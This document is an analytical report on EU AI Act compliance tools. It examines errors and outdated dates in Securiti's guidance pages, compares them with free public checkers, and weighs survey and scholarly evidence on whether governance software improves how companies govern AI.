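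The questionnaire's wording of the Article 25 rule could do more harm than the wrong number. Under the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things: puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The questionnaire lists these three conditions but then applies the rule to readers who "fulfill the above conditions", so a company that meets only one might conclude that the rule doesn't apply to it.

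It is unclear whether Securiti has corrected any of this since March. The hub still linked to the questionnaire in August, with the same introduction.

### Mistakes about banned systems

Securiti's other pages fill the questionnaire's gap on prohibited practices, but not reliably. In October 2026, the worst mistake was on *Applicability of the EU AI Act*, a page for downloading a flowchart. The page said that AI systems with high or "unacceptable" risk face the strictest obligations, including thorough documentation and regular conformity assessments. Unacceptable risk is the usual name for the prohibited tier, and documentation doesn't make a prohibited practice legal. An employer with software that reads its employees' emotions could conclude from this page that paperwork is enough, when in most cases it has to stop using the software.

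The same page says the Act exempts AI systems that are essential for "public security". The Act actually exempts systems used for national security, military or defence purposes. Public security includes ordinary police work, and the Act regulates police use of AI in detail, so this mistake could mislead a police force or a company that sells to one. The page also gives the maximum fine as 6% of turnover, a figure from the Commission's original proposal.

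Baig and Kazmi's *Article 5* goes through the prohibitions one by one, and in November 2025 it covered all eight that then applied. It includes useful detail, such as the exception that allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. But it describes most of the bans as rules about which systems companies may make "available on the market", while the Act generally bans using such systems as well. An employer that sells no AI could wrongly conclude that the prohibitions apply only to its suppliers.

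The hub contains a smaller mistake about social scoring, which it describes as a practice of "government agencies". The final Act also bans social scoring by private companies. Baig and Kazmi's page doesn't limit the ban to government agencies, so the two pages are inconsistent.

### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties was expected. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records the Council's final approval of the new dates on 29 June 2026, four weeks before the changes took effect on 27 July. Orrick published a summary of the changes on 29 July.

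Securiti was much slower to update its pages. On 26 August the hub still described the Act as becoming "fully applicable in 2026 (except for a few provisions)". That was a fair summary before the amendment, but the exceptions now include nearly all the duties for high-risk systems. On 25 October, the download page for *EU AI Act: What Changes Now vs What Starts in 2026* still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. Another page from that month, *August 2, 2025*, described rules that had applied for over a year as "upcoming".

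The download page for *From Law To Practice* comes closest to an update. In late November it mentioned delays in guidance and "shifting regulatory expectations" but gave no new dates, though the white paper itself may give them. Securiti's product page had no new dates in November either.

A company that trusts the old dates will prepare too early and might rush to buy software because it believes it is already breaking the law. That would cost money but would not lead to a fine. The wrong dates make Securiti's products seem more urgently needed, but they are better explained by neglect than by intent, because the company has also left up mistakes that weaken its sales message, such as the 6% fine. An older copy of Securiti's *EU AI Act Historic Timeline & Tracker* shows that the hub has offered articles from "the latest draft" of the Act since at least December 2024, five months after the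 EU published the final law.

A late update is more dangerous when it leaves out the amendment's new ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts this ban as two prohibitions, and none of the Securiti pages above mentions either. A company that offers an image generator and relies on these pages could miss a rule that carries the highest level of fines.

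Other passages exaggerate what companies have to do. The hub classes "all AI applications related to" healthcare, education, recruitment, financial services and several other fields as high-risk, which would include a bank's software for translating its website. The hub's introduction also addresses Vodafone by name and explains why the Act will be "particularly relevant" to it. Securiti may have reused text from a sales pitch. The mention of Vodafone doesn't misstate the law, but it suggests that nobody at Securiti had read the page carefully for some time.

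### The free public checkers

Companies can get similar help from free checkers run by two organisations that don't sell compliance software. The European Commission launched its checker in October 2025 as part of a wider help service, and RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* describes the checker's results as indicative. The other checker comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and runs the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. The institute supports the AI Act, so it is not neutral.

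| | Securiti | European Commission | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user assesses | The organisation and its AI | One AI system or model | One AI system in one role |
| Prohibited practices | Missing | Included | Included |
| Legal text | Partly draft numbering | Official text; unclear whether it includes the July 2026 changes | June 2024 text, without the July 2026 changes |
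| Warning to users | None beside the questions | Beta version | Recommends legal advice |
| Next step | Request a demo | Read the relevant articles | Receive the results by email, if wanted |

The law firm ZwillGen tried out the Commission's tool and, in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), praised it for pointing users to the specific articles that probably apply to them. But users must already know whether they are providers or deployers, and whether they have a general-purpose model or a system built on one, which are the questions ZwillGen's clients need the most help with. The tool also requires users to tick all five parts of the legal definition of an AI system, so someone who is unsure about one part may wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply to them. Securiti's questionnaire has the same two weaknesses, and its faulty definitions make them worse.

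The Commission's tool was still in beta in August 2026 and available only in English. It comes from the institution that proposed the Act, but its answers are not binding. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator* page, the tool does not give legal advice and its output is not an official Commission position.

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* uses the correct definition of an AI system, cites the article behind its questions, and has a public list of corrections. But the latest entry is from July 2025, and the FAQ below the form still gives fines from the European Parliament's negotiating position, such as €40 million for prohibited practices. Securiti's hub is more accurate about fines. The institute has added the new dates to its page on *Article 6*, so users can check the form's answers against that page.

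The Commission's checker is the best place for most companies to start, as long as they check any date against the amended law and ask a lawyer if their role is unclear. Companies using either free tool still have to record the results themselves and update them when a system or the law changes. The institute wants users to fill in its form once for each system and each role, so a company that is both provider and deployer of 20 systems would have to fill it in 40 times. Paid software could save substantial work in storing and updating those answers.

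## How far do vendor tools shape the way companies govern AI?

A company can keep excellent compliance records and still govern its AI badly. Vendors' marketing tends to combine three claims that need different evidence: companies buy these tools, the tools change what companies do, and the changes reduce harm. The evidence that companies buy the tools is fair, though weaker than vendors suggest. The evidence that the tools change companies' behaviour is mostly indirect, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on harm.

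### How many companies buy the tools?

The market research firm Gartner expected companies to spend $492 million on AI governance in 2026 and more than $1 billion in 2030 (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, 2026). Veeam agreed to pay more than three times the 2026 figure for Securiti, so most of Securiti's value almost certainly lay in its data security and privacy software.

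Surveys could show how many companies have a tool, which spending figures don't, and six surveys come close to doing so. IAPP ran two, reported in Fuelle and Sentinella's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) and Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025). Gartner reported results from its own survey in *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025). Software vendors paid for the other three, reported in Transcend's *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the IAPP Global Summit* (2026), Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) and Veeam's *EMEA Organizations Facing a 'Shadow Agent' Crisis* (2026).

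| Survey | Sponsor | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuelle and Sentinella | IAPP, which wrote the report with Credo AI | Spring 2024 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories |
| Jones and colleagues | IAPP | April to June 2025 | More than 600 people in 45 countries and territories |
| Gartner | Gartner | May and June 2025 | 360 respondents from organisations with at least 250 employees, excluding IT software firms |
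| Transcend | Transcend, a privacy software vendor | Published April 2026 | Visitors to its conference booth, number not given |
| Osterman Research | AvePoint, a data management vendor | Published June 2026 | 750 enterprise leaders |
| Veeam | Veeam | Published September 2026 | 1,000 decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |

The share of companies that own an AI governance platform is hard to find. Gartner must have a figure, because it compares owners with non-owners, but neither of its press releases gives one. IAPP's public summary of its 2025 survey doesn't include one either, though IAPP says it will cover the use of technology in separate publications.

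In an IAPP survey, Fuelle and Sentinella found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance and 39% had an AI governance committee. A company can do both without buying any software. People who answer IAPP surveys tend to work in privacy or governance, so 77% is probably too high for companies in general.

In the same survey, 28% of respondents said AI governance was difficult because their compliance technology was either missing or ineffective. Far more, 49%, said their organisation did not understand AI, and the same share said it did not understand its compliance obligations.

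Many vendors sell AI governance tools and services. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) sorts vendors into four categories: policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting. IAPP relied mainly on public information and described what vendors offer, so the report can't show who has bought these tools and services or whether they helped.

### Securiti's place in the market

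Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms on 16 June 2026, according to Truyo (2026), one of the vendors in it. The chart places vendors in a market by their ability to execute and the completeness of their vision. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a companion report published the next day, lists the 13 vendors that Gartner assessed. They include Credo AI, Holistic AI, IBM and OneTrust, but not Securiti or Veeam.

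Gartner's public summary doesn't explain the omission, which isn't necessarily a judgement on quality. Timing is one possible reason, since Veeam launched its combined platform only in May 2026 and the chart shows the market as of that month, according to IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* (2026). Gartner may also think of Securiti as a data security company. But Securiti advertises several of the 13 capabilities that Gartner assessed, including AI discovery, evidence collection and the mapping of data use, so a buyer could reasonably ask Veeam about the omission.

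Securiti has done better in related markets. Gartner's 2026 report on backup software listed the Securiti integration as one of Veeam's three strengths, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Securiti also announced that 95% of the customers who rated its older data-scanning product on a Gartner review site in 2024 would recommend it.

### What do customers report?

No named customer appears to have publicly described how it uses Securiti's software for the AI Act or the AI RMF. Securiti gives anonymous examples on a page for financial companies, including a "global bank" that automated compliance with several regulations and saved more than $10 million through continuous testing. Securiti does not explain how the saving was calculated, and the regulations could all be privacy laws.

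*Securiti Reviews*, on the software ratings site G2, lists ease of use, responsive support and privacy automation among the strengths users praise. These are good signs for a buyer, but they don't show whether a test for Article 10 of the EU AI Act checks the right thing.

Citi comes closest to being a named reference. Emerj wrote up a discussion about AI in financial services between Securiti's staff and Oscar Rodriguez, a vice president at Citi, but the write-up does not present Citi as using the software to comply with AI rules. Citi was also an investor in Securiti through Citi Ventures (Citi, 2024), so an endorsement from the bank would not have been independent.

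### Veeam's survey of perceived need

In a September 2026 survey used in Veeam's marketing, 70% of organisations said that automated AI workflows were handling sensitive company data without full oversight. Censuswide polled 1,000 IT, data and security decision-makers in the UK, Germany, France, the Middle East and Africa, all at organisations with more than 500 employees, according to ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026). The survey also found that 67% of organisations had employees creating autonomous workflows that the IT department could not fully track, and that 40% of respondents worried about personal liability or other consequences of deploying such systems.

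These answers show that managers feel a need for more control, but they do not measure what the workflows did. Full oversight is also a demanding standard, since a company that monitors nine out of ten workflows would still be among the 70%.

The published results provide even less evidence about whether a product would help, because they do not compare companies that use governance software with companies that don't. Such a comparison could easily mislead, because a company that installs a good scanner may discover 50 workflows it did not know about, and would then be more likely to report a problem than a company that has never looked.

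Tim Pfaelzer, who runs Veeam's business in the region, concluded that controlling thousands of agents one by one doesn't scale and that companies should govern the data the agents depend on. He may be right, but Veeam sells products for governing that data. Respondents were also trying other solutions, with 41% of the organisations building their own local or sovereign AI models specifically to deal with shadow AI.

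Osterman Research can compare two years, which Veeam cannot. The share of organisations that could not tell whether their employees were using unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. If that is accurate, the need for better inventories is growing, but the figure again does not show what would meet it.

### Do companies with a platform govern AI better?

Gartner has the only figure that seems to bear directly on this question. In its survey of 360 organisations, those that had deployed an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance than those that had not.

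This correlation could exist even if the software has no effect. A company with a large budget and a capable team is more likely to buy a platform, and would probably govern AI better even without one. Fuelle and Sentinella found that larger organisations with bigger budgets tended to have more mature programmes. A team may also work out good procedures first and then buy software to run them.

Gartner's release also omits the underlying percentages, so a ratio of 3.4 could mean 5% of non-users against 17% of users, or 25% against 85%. It gives no definition of high effectiveness either. If the organisations rated themselves, there is reason for caution. In IAPP's spring 2024 survey, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, even though the EU had not yet published the final law.

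Gartner's earlier release, apparently from the same survey, reports similar results for governance software and for measures that don't require a platform. Organisations that invested in third-party governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value from generative AI. The ratio was 2 for organisations that gave staff role-specific guidance and 1.7 for those that offered ethics training. It was 3.3 for organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk and trusted users, though reverse causation is plausible here because companies usually extend a tool after it has proved useful.

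Gartner, which sells research on the governance technology market, also projects that effective tools could cut regulatory expenses by 20%.

### How compliance routines come to define the law

A better argument that tools could change practice comes from research on older laws. In *Working Law*, the socio-legal scholar Lauren Edelman (2016) asked why inequality by race and sex persisted in American workplaces 50 years after the Civil Rights Act. Part of her answer was "legal endogeneity", a process in which the organisations a law is supposed to regulate shape what people take the law to mean.

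The process begins with a vague law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without defining it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what counted as compliance. They saw their job as protecting the employer from lawsuits, and they created policies, training courses, complaint procedures and diversity officer positions. Some of these measures worked, but others were symbolic, such as a policy nobody enforced or a diversity officer with no power. The measures spread as professionals copied one another, and employees with a grievance faced a procedure their employer had designed.

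*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises how courts then began to accept the procedures as proof. Judges at first merely mentioned that an employer had them. Later they treated them as evidence on whether discrimination had occurred, and eventually some took their mere existence as sufficient evidence that the employer had not discriminated. The Supreme Court contributed to this in 1998 with *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, which gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

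Edelman studied American employers and courts, and the compliance routines she described were carried out by people. Waldman, a law professor, extended the argument to privacy law and software. He attended industry conferences from 2017 to 2019, interviewed privacy professionals, engineers and vendors' executives, sent out surveys, and watched product demonstrations and webinars.

An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, reports that many vendors were coding their own version of privacy law into their products, often without help from lawyers or privacy professionals. One company with 13 employees, none of them lawyers, claimed to make it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation". Almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as generally achieving GDPR compliance, although most of the products addressed at most two or three of the law's many requirements.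 Products tended to cover the parts of the law that an engineer could turn into code.

Waldman's research is good evidence of what vendors built and how they sold it, but weaker evidence of the software's effects. He found some interviewees through other interviewees, so they were not a random sample, and he did not measure whether companies that bought the software protected privacy worse than companies that didn't.

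### Does this carry over to AI tools?

The point about vendors' interpretations applies well to the AI Act, which has many vague terms, such as training data that are "sufficiently representative", and many duties to keep documents. Most of the official standards that would settle the details don't exist yet. The gaps in Securiti's mapping and the errors in its guides show that the company also makes interpretive choices, some of them wrong.

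A default setting can contain such a choice. One vendor might flag a tool whenever one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. The hiring tool that shortlisted 15% of men and 9% of women would fail this test, because the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Another vendor might allow a gap of up to ten percentage points, and the same tool would pass with a gap of six. The AI Act contains neither threshold. Every employer that keeps the default lets its vendor decide how much inequality is worth investigating.

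Edelman's last stage, in which courts defer to these routines, is only a prediction for the AI Act. The duties for most high-risk systems start in December 2027, so no court has had to decide whether passing the checks on a dashboard counts as evidence that a company met them. Vendors will also have less room to interpret the Act themselves as the official standards come out.

No authority enforces the AI RMF, so a misreading of it is less likely to be corrected than a misreading of the EU AI Act. If several large vendors decide that a completed form satisfies MEASURE 2.11, many companies may come to believe it. The legal consequences of such a mistake are milder, though, because the framework is voluntary.

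### The case for the tools

Companies still have reason to use software, because manual lists of AI systems go out of date quickly. In a survey at Transcend's booth, fewer than one respondent in five reported a complete and maintained inventory of the AI systems with access to customer data, and nearly two-thirds were still building one. Visitors to a privacy vendor's booth are not a representative sample, but they are likely to care more than most people about keeping such an inventory.

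Gartner argues that a one-time audit is not enough, because both AI systems and the rules keep changing. A company with automatic daily records can tell a regulator in 2028 who could open a training dataset in 2027, which it probably couldn't do with only an annual questionnaire.

Waldman accepts much of this. He writes that outside vendors can do things that companies, especially start-ups, can't do in-house, and that their platforms can supply information needed for compliance. He objects when a product builds in a particular interpretation of the law. By that test, a list of the AI models that can read the payroll database is fairly harmless, but a green tick for compliance with Article 10 deserves suspicion. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since even an inventory depends on someone's definition of an AI system.

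Securiti's software also lets customers add their own controls. The employer with the hiring tool could require a named recruiter to reread 20 rejected applications every month and record any that the tool got wrong. The vendor's reading of the law would then matter less. But writing a good control takes expertise. Waldman points out that large companies have the staff to examine vendors' products and the bargaining power to get them adapted. Small companies are more likely to accept the defaults and less able to notice when one is wrong.

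Some of Edelman's academic readers defend compliance routines more generally. Stryker's *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers do not always cause harm when they translate law into their own procedures. Albiston's *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) discusses the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective.

One plausible condition is that somebody has the power to act on what the procedure reveals. According to a case study in Fuelle and Sentinella's report, a core team at Mastercard screens the company's AI projects and sends any that are potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders. Software could prepare the files for such a council and would probably speed up its work. But a company that bought the software without setting up a council would have nobody to review the files.

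### Do the tools reduce harm?

A tool can make a company's governance of AI worse if it measures the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, looked for this problem in tools that governments and international bodies had published or promoted, from questionnaires to software. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that academic research had shown to be problematic for judging an AI system's fairness or explainability. VentureBeat reports that the review covered 18 tools, which would make that share seven tools.

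The review is now three years old, did not cover commercial platforms such as Securiti's, and counted tools that merely mentioned one of the measures. Still, Kaye and Dixon's main worry applies to any product that turns a difficult judgement into a score, because people may trust the score and stop investigating. They also found at least 12 items with such measures in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, where Credo AI also has an entry, so being listed there does not guarantee quality.

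Kaye has since studied what happens when people use AI governance tools, and presented the research at the fourth European Workshop on AI Fairness, according to Privacy on the Ground's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*. Research on how tools work in use is more relevant to a buyer than a review of their contents.

No study appears to have compared the harm done by AI at companies with and without a governance platform. Such a study would be difficult but possible. A large company could install the software in a random half of its departments a year before the rest, and have outside auditors look for wrongful rejections, leaked data and unregistered AI systems in both halves. The auditors would have to count the incidents themselves, because departments with the software would probably notice and record more of them.

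Individual buyers could run cheaper tests before signing a contract. They could set up ten unapproved AI tools, some on the company's own cloud account and some hidden in third-party services, and count how many the scanner finds. They could also pick 20 controls the software marked as passed and ask a lawyer and an engineer to check each one by hand.
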